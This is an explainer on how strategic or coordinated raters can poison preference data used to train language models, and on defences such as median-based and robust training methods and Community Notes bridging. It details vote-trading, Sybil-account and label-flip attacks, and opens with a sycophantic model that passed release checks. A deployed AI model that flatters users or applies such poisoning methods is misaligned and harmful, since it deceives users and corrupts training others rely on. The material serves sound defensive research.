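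It does show how an unwanted change can pass a developer's checks. The new version did well in the company's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of feedback helped to train the model and to approve it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. A developer is even less likely to have a test for the specific brand or coding habit that a campaign promotes.

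OpenAI does not attribute the episode to an organized group. The research teams above simulated their attackers, and none reports a real campaign that changed a deployed model through false preference labels. This is weak evidence that no campaign has succeeded, because companies seldom publish their preference data, and an outsider who notices a model favouring some product can't easily tell whether false votes, sincere votes or text from the web caused it.

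## Training methods that remove the gain from lying

Unlike the attackers simulated in poisoning experiments, a strategic rater lies only if doing so leads to a model they like better, so a different training method could remove the reason to lie. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules affect people's incentives, offers two approaches. A developer can combine votes so that lying never improves the result for the liar, or pay raters so that they lose more by lying than they gain. Both approaches work much better against one rater than against a group.

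### How one rater gains by lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numbers called features, which might measure its length or politeness, and give each rater a weight for each feature. A rater's reward for an answer is the sum of each feature times its weight. Raters vote on a fixed list of answer pairs, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts their rewards into the probability of each vote. A dishonest rater picks false weights and votes as if they were real.

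A rater gains by lying if the lie raises the reward they can expect from the finished model, judged by their true preferences. A training method is ε-strategyproof if this gain never exceeds ε, and fully strategyproof if the gain is never positive.

A method that maximizes the raters' total reward fails this test. Suppose rater 1 cares only about the first of two features, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer *b* has (3/4, 0). The table shows the rewards the method calculates when rater 1 votes honestly and when rater 1 pretends to have weights (1, −1).

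| Rater 1's votes | Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Honest | *b* | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| False | *a* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| False | *b* | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

The lie changes the selection from *a*, which wins under honest voting, to *b*. This raises rater 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's from 1/2 to zero.

Rater 1 lies by exaggerating a real preference for *b*. The true gap is only 1/4, so an honest rater 1 would choose *b* over *a* about 56% of the time. The false weights widen the gap to 3/4, which raises that rate to 68%. On this pair, the rater has to change only about 12 votes in 100, and none of them would look odd.

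A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater. If rater 1 pretends that *a* is worthless to them, they appear to be the worst-off rater under *a*, and the method switches to *b*. A single liar can also do far more damage than in the example if every other rater has only mild preferences. By claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, the liar can outweigh all the others and reduce total reward from near its maximum to almost nothing.

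### What it costs to rule out every lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, however much data it has, will in some cases achieve only about 1/*k* of the best possible total reward, where *k* is the number of raters.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater whose reward is 1 for their favourite, just under 1 for their second choice and almost nothing for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, any such rule must be a mixture of rules that depend on only one voter and rules that let only two options win.

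Suppose 100 raters have 100 different favourites but share a second choice. Choosing that shared answer gives a total reward of nearly 100, while choosing any one rater's favourite gives about 1. The two-option rules rarely help, because each can elect only two answers and the shared answer could be any of a great many.

The proof depends on cases where raters must settle for one of several answers. If a model could give all the raters what they care about most at once, the conflict would disappear. Kleine Buening and colleagues base their own method on a version of this assumption.

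### Taking the median rater

The method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the list of weights that makes a rater's votes most probable.

1. The developer fits a separate list of weights to each rater's votes.
2. Around each list, the developer marks out a confidence set, the range of weights that the votes do not rule out.
3. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the raters' weights, and repeats this for every combination of weights from the confidence sets.
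4. The developer trains the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The last step is the pessimistic one. It avoids models that look good only because of errors in the estimates.

This method removes the gain from lying by using the median. Suppose three raters give politeness the weights 0.2, 0.5 and −3. The average is about −0.8, which would make the model rude, but the median is 0.2, which keeps it polite. The third rater could report −300 without changing the median, and can move it only by reporting a weight above 0.2, which would raise it when that rater wants it lower.

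With several features, a rater might still gain on one by lying about another. To prevent this, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable models form a hyperrectangle, meaning that any level of one feature can be combined with any level of the others. The best model then sets each feature to its maximum if the raters' median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if that median is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so no rater gains by voting against their own preference.

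If the developer knew each rater's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. In practice the developer has to estimate them from votes, which leaves room for a small gain. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on that gain is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of pairs each rater judges. The factor κ is larger when a rater's pairs say little about some of the models that could result. Four times as many votes per rater halve the limit. A rater may still benefit from exaggerating in an honest direction, but this does no harm, because it only makes the sign of the weight clearer.

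The model's shortfall from the best possible average reward has a limit with two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

κ* measures how well the raters' pairs cover the best model. Adding raters shrinks the first part but enlarges the second unless each rater also judges more pairs. Going from 10 raters to 100 without enlarging the second part takes 100 times as many votes from each rater, or 1,000 times as many in total. This is an upper limit, so the method may need far fewer votes in practice.

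The first part is also too optimistic when opinions are lopsided, because it assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the median stays at 1 and the average at −0.6 however many raters there are. The method would then promote a feature that does more harm than good.

The method also requires rewards to be weighted sums of features that the developer already knows. The developer must know who cast each vote and have many votes from each person. A professional workforce could meet the last two conditions, but users of feedback buttons mostly could not, since they rarely react and can open several accounts. The box assumption is doubtful for language models in any case, because an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results mathematically and do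 not test the method on real raters or a language model.

### Matching the raters' vote shares

When a model must repeatedly choose between two options, another approach is to have it pick each one as often as raters voted for it. A vote can then only make the chosen option more likely, so each rater does best by voting for the one they prefer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this rule is strategyproof when rewards are weighted sums of features. The rule is a form of random dictatorship, since it has the same effect as drawing a rater at random for every question and following their vote. One model can reproduce the average effect on every rater, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to train a model for each person.

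In their analysis, ordinary RLHF comes close to this rule. If a model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect on each rater is the same as if a randomly drawn rater had answered every question. This makes RLHF strategyproof when raters always vote for the option they prefer. When they vote with some randomness, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a rater can still gain by voting more decisively than they feel.

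This seems to contradict the finding that 11 raters can swing a contest of 100 by burying a rival, but the model in this analysis chooses between two options and uses its scores directly as probabilities. A chatbot can give many answers, and strong optimization turns a small lead in score into near certainty. Much of the gain from lying therefore seems to come from strong optimization, and optimizing less aggressively would reduce it.

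Matching vote shares ignores how strongly people feel. If a large majority mildly prefers one option and a few people badly need the other, the rule mostly picks the majority's option. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit relative to the best total reward. They found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences, one of which covered 2,387 annotators' choices between language model answers. In that set, the rule still left some annotators worse off than random choices would have.

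### Groups that trade votes

These guarantees all assume one liar, but on a single scale the median also resists groups. In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied single-peaked preferences, where each rater has an ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) recounts his proof that, for such preferences, a rule that resists every lone liar also resists every group of liars.

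A group can raise the median only if at least one member whose ideal point is at or below the median reports a point above it. That member ends up with a worse result, so the group cannot make all its members better off. This assumes that members care only about the result, but a campaign can pay the member who loses to make up for it.

With several features, colluding raters can all gain by trading votes. Suppose three raters use the median method on three features, each of which the model can set to 1 or −1. Each rater strongly wants one feature and mildly dislikes the other two.

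| Rater | Weights | Reward after honest votes | Reward after raters 1 and 2 trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −2, −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2, 3, −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −2, −2, 3 | 1 | −7 |
| Total | | 3 | −1 |

Honest votes go two to one against every feature, so the model sets all three to −1. If raters 1 and 2 both pretend to like the first two features, the model sets those to 1 and both raters gain at rater 3's expense, which neither could have done alone. In a larger pool, the traders need only enough votes to reverse the majority on each feature. Under the vote-share rule, every vote shifts a probability, so any two raters with suitable preferences can profit from a trade without reversing a majority.

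Redesigning the median is unlikely to fix this. In *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018) studied rules for choosing a point in two or more dimensions when each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal point. They proved that if a rule involves no chance and respects unanimous agreement, it can resist manipulation by every group only by making one person a dictator. Their theorem doesn't cover rewards that are weighted sums, but the trade above shows that those rewards have the same weakness.

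The feature-by-feature median fails under these assumptions when three raters' ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median is then (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each ideal point. If all three raters report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) instead, the distance falls to about 0.82 for each of them. Adding randomness to the rule helps little. If shifting every report by the same amount must also shift the result by that amount, the result always lies on the line between two particular raters' points.

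*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, for three or more people, the feature-by-feature median has the best worst-case performance of any rule that treats everyone alike and under which no one can gain by lying alone.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports, is a popular alternative in secure machine learning. On a single scale it is the ordinary median, but with more dimensions one person can gain by lying. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) shows that the proportional gain has no upper limit in contrived cases, but does have one, with high probability, when there are many voters who report independently. Coordinated reports violate that condition. A liar does best by shifting their report towards the issue that already divides the other voters most.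 If everyone did this, the most polarized issue would crowd out the rest.

A group that does not know how others will vote has fewer options. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) calls a joint lie obvious if the members can recognize its advantage just by comparing the outcomes possible after honest votes with those possible after false ones. The lie must either rule out a result that all members consider worse than anything it leaves possible, or allow a result that they all consider better than anything possible after honest votes.

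No group smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation under a rule that always elects an option ranked first by more than half the voters. Every Condorcet rule meets this condition. With three or more options and an odd number of voters, some groups with a bare majority do have an obvious manipulation. The result for smaller groups is reassuring when feedback data is private, but a group that can see a leaderboard or test a released model knows much more than the definition of an obvious manipulation assumes.

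### Capping what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues limit how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite answer, rather than trying to make groups honest. Their method, population-proportional alignment, approximates random dictatorship using only pairwise votes.

Raters whose favourite is answer A vote for A in every comparison, so the share of raters who like A best cannot exceed A's share of the vote in its worst head-to-head result. The method calculates this ceiling, *u*, for every answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to it.

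In the earlier example, 45 raters rank A over B over C, 30 rank B over A over C, and 25 rank C over B over A. The ceilings are 45% for A, 55% for B and 25% for C, so the model gives A 36% of the time, B 44% and C 20%. Unlike under Borda, the first 20 buriers change nothing, because B's worst result is still its contest with A. With 26 buriers, A's share rises to just under 38%. If all 45 of A's supporters bury B, it reaches 45%, the same as their share of the raters.

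In general, a group that makes up a share *w* of the raters can raise its favourite's probability to at most

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \le \frac{1 + w}{2}$$

The simple form on the right is weak for small groups, since it allows a group of 10% to reach 55%. The form on the left is more useful. Its limit for a group of that size never exceeds 53%, and it falls to 25% if only 30% of raters prefer the group's answer to its strongest rival, and to 10% if nobody outside the group does. A small group can get close to the maximum only with an answer that most other raters also prefer to each rival, so it would hardly be overriding them.

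Kim and colleagues tested manipulation on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When one group lied, its favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. It rose by less than 0.1 points under a version of the researchers' method that leans slightly towards popular answers. The protection made the recommendations less popular, with raters preferring the purely proportional method's choices to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The researchers also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters but did not test whether a group could manipulate it.

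The cap treats raters with the same favourite as a group and protects only against a rise in that favourite. It does not protect against supporters of different answers who agree to promote a third. As with random dictatorship, a rater can also gain by using extra accounts.

### Paying for honest votes

Several research teams have adapted the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report imposes on everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a version by Sun and colleagues that combines several reward models and another by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken for online advertising.

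In the two-rater example, an honest rater 1 gets a reward of 1/2 and pays nothing, because rater 2 would have chosen *a* anyway. Lying changes the result to *b* and lowers rater 2's reward by 1/2, so rater 1 has to pay that amount. Rater 1 gets a reward of 3/4 from *b*, which leaves 1/4 after the payment, less than the 1/2 from honesty.

Two people who collude can avoid the charge. Suppose an honest rater values *a* over *b* by 10, while two others value *b* over *a* by 1 each. If both of them claim a value of 11, *b* wins. Either claim alone would outweigh the honest rater's 10, so removing one colluder would not change the result, and neither pays anything. One person with two accounts can do the same.

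Charges also fail to stop a sponsor with an outside interest. A company that expects its product to profit from *b* may willingly pay the full charge. Charges are hard to apply to feedback buttons, because volunteers are unlikely to agree to pay for their votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, so their method does not use them.

Hao and Duan adjust raters' influence instead of charging them. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' description, raters vote one after another, the developer takes a weighted average, and accurate raters gain weight over time. This gives a lone rater a reason to stay honest, but the developer needs a standard for accuracy. If the standard is agreement with other raters, members of a group can make each other look accurate by voting alike. If it is a set of questions with known answers, members can answer those honestly to gain weight,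 then use that weight to vote dishonestly on the campaign's topic.

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it as a way to elicit honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check against. In the simplest version, output agreement, two raters judge the same pair and earn a bonus if their answers match.

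Suppose output agreement pays a rater 10 cents for matching another randomly chosen rater, and 73% of honest raters choose A over B. A lone rater who votes for B instead of A gives up 4.6 cents on average, so a sponsor could buy 1,000 false votes for slightly more than $46. Once about 32% of the raters on that pair vote for B as part of the campaign, voting for B earns more than voting for A, so even raters outside the campaign have a reason to vote for B. Output agreement also gives honest raters with minority opinions a financial reason to hide them.

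Bayesian truth serum asks raters both to vote and to predict how others will vote. It pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted, so an honest minority view can still earn it. A group can exploit this by voting for the same answer and predicting that hardly anyone else will, which makes the answer appear more common than predicted.

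## Training and ranking methods that limit the damage from false votes

Saboteurs and paid voters can still lie when a method removes the gain from lying, so robust methods limit the damage from false votes. Their designers assume that some share of the data, called the corruption fraction, could take any values, and calculate how far that share can move the result. A method's breakdown point is the smallest corruption fraction that lets an attacker move the result arbitrarily far from the result honest data would give.

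### Averages, medians and close splits

Suppose 100 raters, ten of them in a campaign, score how polite a model should be on a scale with no limits. Any one of the ten can move the average as far as they like by reporting a large enough number, so the average's breakdown point is practically zero.

The median is much harder to move. If all ten members report an extremely high value, 50 of the 90 honest reports lie below the median instead of 45, so it rises from the 50th percentile of the honest reports to about the 56th. If the honest reports follow a bell curve, the median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations, and reporting even higher numbers doesn't move it further. A campaign with 30% of the raters could move it to the 71st percentile. A campaign needs 50% of the raters to move the median without limit. This share is called the breakdown point, and no method that treats all raters alike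 can have a higher one, because nothing in the reports would show which half was honest.

A move of six percentiles is small only if many honest raters are near the middle. Suppose instead that 52% of the honest raters want a score of 0 and 48% want a score of 1. Of the 90 honest raters, about 47 report 0 and 43 report 1. Ten campaign votes for 1 bring its total to 53, and the median changes from 0 to 1. A campaign making up slightly less than 4% of all raters would have been enough.

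In this case the average moves only from 0.48 to 0.53, because nobody can report more than 1. Pairwise votes are limited in the same way, because a rater can only choose one of two answers. A breakdown point of 50% guarantees that the result stays within the range of honest opinion, but when honest raters fall on both sides of a question, a small campaign can still decide which side wins. The Pessimistic Median also has this weakness, because it effectively takes a majority vote on each feature.

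### Capping each rater's influence

A developer can instead limit how much any one person changes the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) defines a property called Lipschitz resilience, under which removing one rater's votes changes an item's score by at most a fixed amount *L*. A campaign of *F* raters can then move a score by at most *F* times *L*.

Neither the average nor the median has this property. If nobody else has rated an item, one false rater can set its median to any value, and a platform with far more items than its raters can cover will have many such items. The researchers therefore add a penalty that pulls the median towards zero. Their regularized median is the value of *z* that minimizes

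$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where θ*ₙ* is the score from rater *n*. Unless *z* lands exactly on someone's score, it equals *L* times the difference between the number of raters above it and the number below it.

Suppose 52 raters report −1 and 48 report 1. With *L* at 0.1, the regularized median is −0.4. If 11 campaign members join and report 1, the regularized median rises to 0.7, a change of 11 times *L*. The ordinary median would jump from −1 to 1. With *L* at 0.01, the regularized median moves only from −0.04 to 0.07. The campaign still changes the sign of the item's score, but a system that ranks items by score would barely move the item.

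A tight cap also limits the influence of sincere raters. With *L* at 0.01, 20 people who all report 1 can raise an item's score only to 0.2, and raising it to 1 takes 100 people.

Raters also use scales differently, so the full method, Mehestan, first adjusts each rater's scores by comparing them with other raters' scores for the same items. It limits each rater's influence at this stage too. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers preferences that all raters share, provided that their ratings overlap and each item has enough raters. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and *L* at 0.1, their formula gives a requirement of about 1,280 raters per item, though the real requirement may be lower. Halving *L* doubles the formula's result.

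In simulations with 150 honest raters and 300 items, setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and improved it when malicious raters took part. The malicious raters all submitted the same random scores, a much cruder attack than a campaign with a target would use. When honest raters had scored very few of the same items, a simpler method that rescaled each person's scores separately was more accurate.

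Tournesol, an open-source video recommendation platform, uses an adapted version of Mehestan. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, one of the Mehestan researchers, is also affiliated with Tournesol. Contributors compare videos, and a generalized Bradley-Terry model turns each person's comparisons into scores before the platform combines them. The cap on influence applies to each account, so a campaign could get around it with fake (Sybil) accounts. Tournesol therefore gives more voting power to accounts with email addresses from trusted domains and to people whom trusted contributors vouch for.

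### Ranking items when voters collude

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies rankings built from pairwise votes when some voters are Byzantine, a computer science term for participants who may behave in any way, including by coordinating. The paper assumes that these voters know the items' true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and that the honest voters all follow a single Bradley-Terry model.

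Rank-Centrality, a standard ranking method, uses a random walk that moves between items, more often towards winners than losers, and scores each item by how much time the walk spends there. With honest voters, the error shrinks as votes accumulate, but if a fixed share of voters always choose the weaker item, the error can stay above a minimum proportional to that share, no matter how many votes the operator collects. In a simulation with 200 items, the ranking was close to random once about 30% of voters did this.

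Byzantine Spectral Ranking filters the voters before ranking the items. For each item, the operator asks a group of voters to compare it with the same list of rivals. The algorithm then searches for sets of rivals on which too many voters give answers far from the group's median, and discards those voters' answers about that item. It tolerates a few outliers because they can't do much harm.

The method has a proven error limit as long as fewer than half of the voters are malicious. The theorem requires more votes for each pair as the malicious share approaches half, and going from 40% to 45% quadruples the number. At 50% or more, no method can work for every set of scores. For example, if honest and malicious voters each make up half of the total and vote according to different sets of scores, swapping their roles produces the same votes, so no algorithm can be right in both cases.

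The thresholds in the proof are so lenient that, with fewer than about 10²¹ items, the faster version of the algorithm removes nobody and gives the same result as Rank-Centrality. In their simulations, Datar and colleagues used stricter thresholds, which the proof does not cover. The error was then about half that of Rank-Centrality, even under the attack that worked best against the new method. They also tested the slower version on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It reduced the error in most cases but improved the order only slightly, partly because five of the ten kinds were almost equally popular.

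An operator has to assign comparisons to voters before voting begins, and each voter has to complete a list of comparisons that all include the same item. A company could ask this of paid annotators, but visitors to a public leaderboard arrive and leave whenever they like.

### Reward models fitted to partly false data

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who sees the whole dataset and then alters any pairs, up to a known fraction. The attacker can change the answers' features as well as the labels. The defence relies on trimming:

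1. The developer fits a reward model to the data.
2. The developer sets aside the pairs that this model explains worst, in a number equal to the assumed corruption fraction.
3. The developer refits the model to the remaining pairs and repeats the process, choosing afresh which pairs to set aside, until the fit stops improving.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the features that determine the reward. If the pairs provide enough information about every feature, the limit on the model's shortfall grows almost in proportion to the corruption fraction. Under weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of that fraction. Cutting corruption from 4% to 1% halves the square-root limit but lowers the fourth-root limit by only 29%. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world, a simple artificial environment, and left language models to future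 work.

A narrow campaign can get past this defence. Suppose 100 pairs in a dataset of a million concern one company, and a campaign supplies 60 of them. The corruption fraction is only 0.006%, but most of the evidence on that topic is false. The fitted model will tend to follow the 60, so the 40 honest pairs will fit worst and trimming may remove them. The strongest guarantee requires every feature's coverage, measured on the theorem's scale, to be at least five times the corruption fraction, and a topic this rare could easily fall short.

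Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every vote but give each one its own correction, δ. The probability that a rater chooses answer A over B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \delta)}}$$

The method adds a penalty of λ for each unit of correction, so most corrections stay at zero and only surprising votes are corrected. In ordinary training, a very surprising vote has a weight close to 1, but the formula for the corrections limits every vote's weight to at most λ.

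This helps if surprising votes are mistakes. In the example where 73 raters choose A and 27 choose B, setting λ to 0.5 widens the fitted gap from 0.99 to 1.48, because the minority's votes lose some of their weight. But the method favours whichever side has the majority, even if a campaign created it. When 10% of raters turn a 52–48 split into a false majority of about 53 to 47, setting λ to 0.5 widens the gap in the campaign's favour from 0.13 to 0.24.

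The proof holds even if an attacker chooses the false labels deliberately, but their number must grow more slowly than the dataset for the error to vanish. If 5% of the labels are false, the upper bound on the error stays above zero however much data the developer collects. The bound also weights errors by how often each comparison appears in the data, so a large error on a rare topic adds little to the total.

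Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. In the harshest test, they flipped the labels on the clearest comparisons, where one movement was much better than the other. The table shows each robot's performance under ordinary fitting and under the robust method, as a percentage of what it achieved when trained on the true reward.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
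|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94, 90 | 88, 92 | 19, 29 |
| 12.5% | 84, 87 | 75, 82 | 15, 19 |
| 25% | 9, 21 | 21, 26 | 8, 16 |

The robust method usually did better, but some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. At 25%, both methods failed badly.

The team also added the corrections to DPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model. On Anthropic's dialogue data with no added false labels, an AI judge preferred the corrected model to its starting version 64% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with ordinary DPO. On a summarization task, the figures were 62% and 58%. The corrected model also did better when the researchers flipped labels at random, but they did not test coordinated flips on the language model.

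### Corrections for random flips

Other methods estimate how often labels are wrong and correct for the errors. If 73% of raters prefer A and 10% of all labels flip at random, A's recorded share will be about 68.4%. A developer who knows the flip rate can subtract 10 percentage points and divide by 0.8 to recover the original 73%.

Noise-corrected DPO builds this calculation into training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) extends the method to cases where labels on some pairs are more likely to be flipped than labels on others, by fitting a model of the flipping process alongside the language model. Its central theorem states that, with the right flip probabilities and unlimited data, training on the flipped labels gives the same result as training on clean ones. The flipping model converges quickly if training starts from an accurate estimate of the true preferences, but a developer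 may not have one for a topic that a campaign has targeted.

Random flips can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it unless they affect at least half the labels. A campaign can reverse it with fewer false votes because they all go the same way. In the 52–48 example, the campaign cuts the honest majority's share to 46.8%. Correcting for 10% random flips then lowers it further, to 46%, because the correction assumes that random flips shrank the false majority and adds votes back to it.

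*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses deliberate flips. In a simplified form of DPO, the effect of a flip depends on how much the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate in advance which flips would do the most damage. The paper's Trim-K method removes the *K* pairs with the largest potential effect, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Both should hinder an attack like RankPoison, which flips pairs with large differences in length. But pairs that differ a lot can also teach a model the most, and these methods remove or down-weight them even if nobody has flipped them. An attacker who knows about the defence could also flip a larger number of less influential pairs.

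Developers can also use Yang and colleagues' lower bounds to check whether an attack with a given number of flips could succeed. But the bounds apply only to the simplified form of DPO, and they cover one target model at a time, so a developer has to guess which model an attacker wants to produce.

### Defences during live training

In online RLHF, the developer collects new votes during training, so false votes can influence which behaviours the model tries next. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues argue that earlier robust methods, including noise-corrected DPO, assume the noise isn't designed to mislead the model. They say the same of the trimming method, although it assumes an attacker who can inspect the data and choose what to change.

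Their own system compares each new behaviour with a fixed baseline *m* times. The attacker can change at most *C* of those votes, and the developer knows *C*. No defence can work if the attacker can change as many votes as they like. The system replaces the behaviour's share of the votes, *o*, with a higher one:

$$o' = o + \frac{C}{C+m}(1-o)$$

With 100 votes, up to ten of which may be false, a share of 63% rises to about 66%. The increase encourages the model to keep trying behaviours that an attacker may have marked down. But it doesn't change the order of the behaviours, so the guarantee also depends on having far more honest votes than false ones.

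In a simulated test on an 11-by-11 grid, the defended learner took the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as an undefended learner that was not attacked. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the reported settings let the attacker change fewer than one vote in a million. They also imply trillions of votes on each action, far more than human raters could supply. The test does not include an undefended learner under the same small attack, so the attack may have done little harm even without the defence.

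### Counting votes or counting raters

The guarantees for trimming and outlier corrections assume a limit on the number of false votes, while those for influence caps and Byzantine ranking assume a limit on the number of false raters. These limits are equivalent only if everyone votes equally often. If a campaign's members make up 1% of a feedback button's users but vote 20 times as often as everyone else, they cast about 17% of the votes. A developer who counts raters avoids this problem but has to know who cast each vote.

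A harder problem is that votes alone can't always distinguish a campaign from a sincere minority. Suppose 5% of raters speak a dialect and consistently prefer answers written in it. A campaign with 5% of the raters could cast the same votes. If a method that uses only the votes cancels the campaign's influence, it also cancels the minority's. Trimming, outlier corrections and Byzantine ranking all assume that honest raters share one set of true scores, so sincere disagreement looks like corruption.

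When Bukharin and colleagues fitted their corrections to real data, the method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue votes and 10.8% of the summarization votes as outliers. An AI judge agreed with the flagged votes less often than with the others, which the researchers take as evidence that the method found mistakes. But the judge would also disagree with raters who had unusual tastes and voted sincerely.

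Influence caps are gentler because they leave a minority some effect on the result. However, Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with such a cap can always recover a preference that only a majority of active raters share. To remove a campaign's influence while keeping that of a minority that votes the same way, a developer needs information from outside the disputed votes, such as who the raters are or how they vote on other subjects.

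## Rules that require agreement between opposing camps

One way to tell a campaign from broad support is to look at how its members vote on other subjects. Bridging does this by counting support for an item only to the extent that it comes from raters who usually disagree. The best-documented example is Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors with different viewpoints find it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can test attacks on real data.

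### How the score treats a bloc

A contributor rates a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues explain in *Gaming Consensus* (2026), the core of the algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* by adding four terms:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall mean, *iᵤ* is the rater's leniency, *iₙ* is the note's quality, and *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm is given no information about anyone's politics. It chooses all these numbers together to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values, so raters who like the same notes get similar viewpoints. Each viewpoint is a single positive or negative number, which on X usually corresponds to political orientation. X publishes a note if its quality is above 0.40 and its viewpoint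 is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to further checks.

Once each rater's viewpoint and leniency are fixed, scoring a note is like fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each point is a rater, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus the mean and the rater's leniency, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality. If one camp loves a note and the other hates it, the line is steep but not very high at viewpoint zero.

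The table applies this to two camps with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5, using X's penalties and typical values for the mean and leniency.

| Votes from the camp at 0.5 | Votes from the camp at −0.5 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful | None | 0.28 |
| 1,000 helpful | None | 0.29 |
| 90 helpful | 10 not helpful | 0.19 |
| 90 helpful | 10 helpful | 0.54 |
| 50 helpful | 50 helpful | 0.61 |

A bloc of 1,000 votes has little more effect than a bloc of 100. The algorithm penalizes quality five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it attributes most one-sided support to a shared viewpoint. A note with 90 votes for and 10 against would win easily under majority rule, but this algorithm scores it far below 0.40.

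The same arithmetic lets either camp block a note, and the smaller camp needs very few votes to do it. If 90 raters from one camp and ten from the other all like a note, it scores 0.54. If four of those ten vote "not helpful" instead, the score drops just below 0.40, and X doesn't publish a note that 96% of its raters liked. With 50 raters in each camp, blocking the note would take 23 "not helpful" votes from one camp. A campaign trying to block a note therefore needs fewer votes if it joins the camp with fewer raters.

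Accounts with little history are another weak point. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalties pull a new rater's viewpoint towards zero, so the algorithm treats the rater as neutral. It counts support from neutral raters towards a note's quality, because a shared viewpoint can't explain that support. On the core score alone, 14 "helpful" votes from such accounts would be enough to publish a note that nobody else had rated.

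### Voting good notes down

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, measured how many hostile raters it takes to block good notes. They simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, assigning a viewpoint to each rater and note and a quality to each note. They then generated about 1.84 million ratings, matched to the pattern of real ratings on X, and ran X's open-source algorithm on them. Because they had set each note's quality, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

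In one simulated test, some raters voted down good notes with one viewpoint and otherwise rated honestly. Once they made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the good notes they targeted, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected. The 20% figure applies when honest raters are not polarized and rate notes from both sides equally. In less favourable conditions, hostile raters could block 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of all raters. The average note in the simulation had 92 ratings, so 5% to 20% is roughly five to 18 hostile votes per note.

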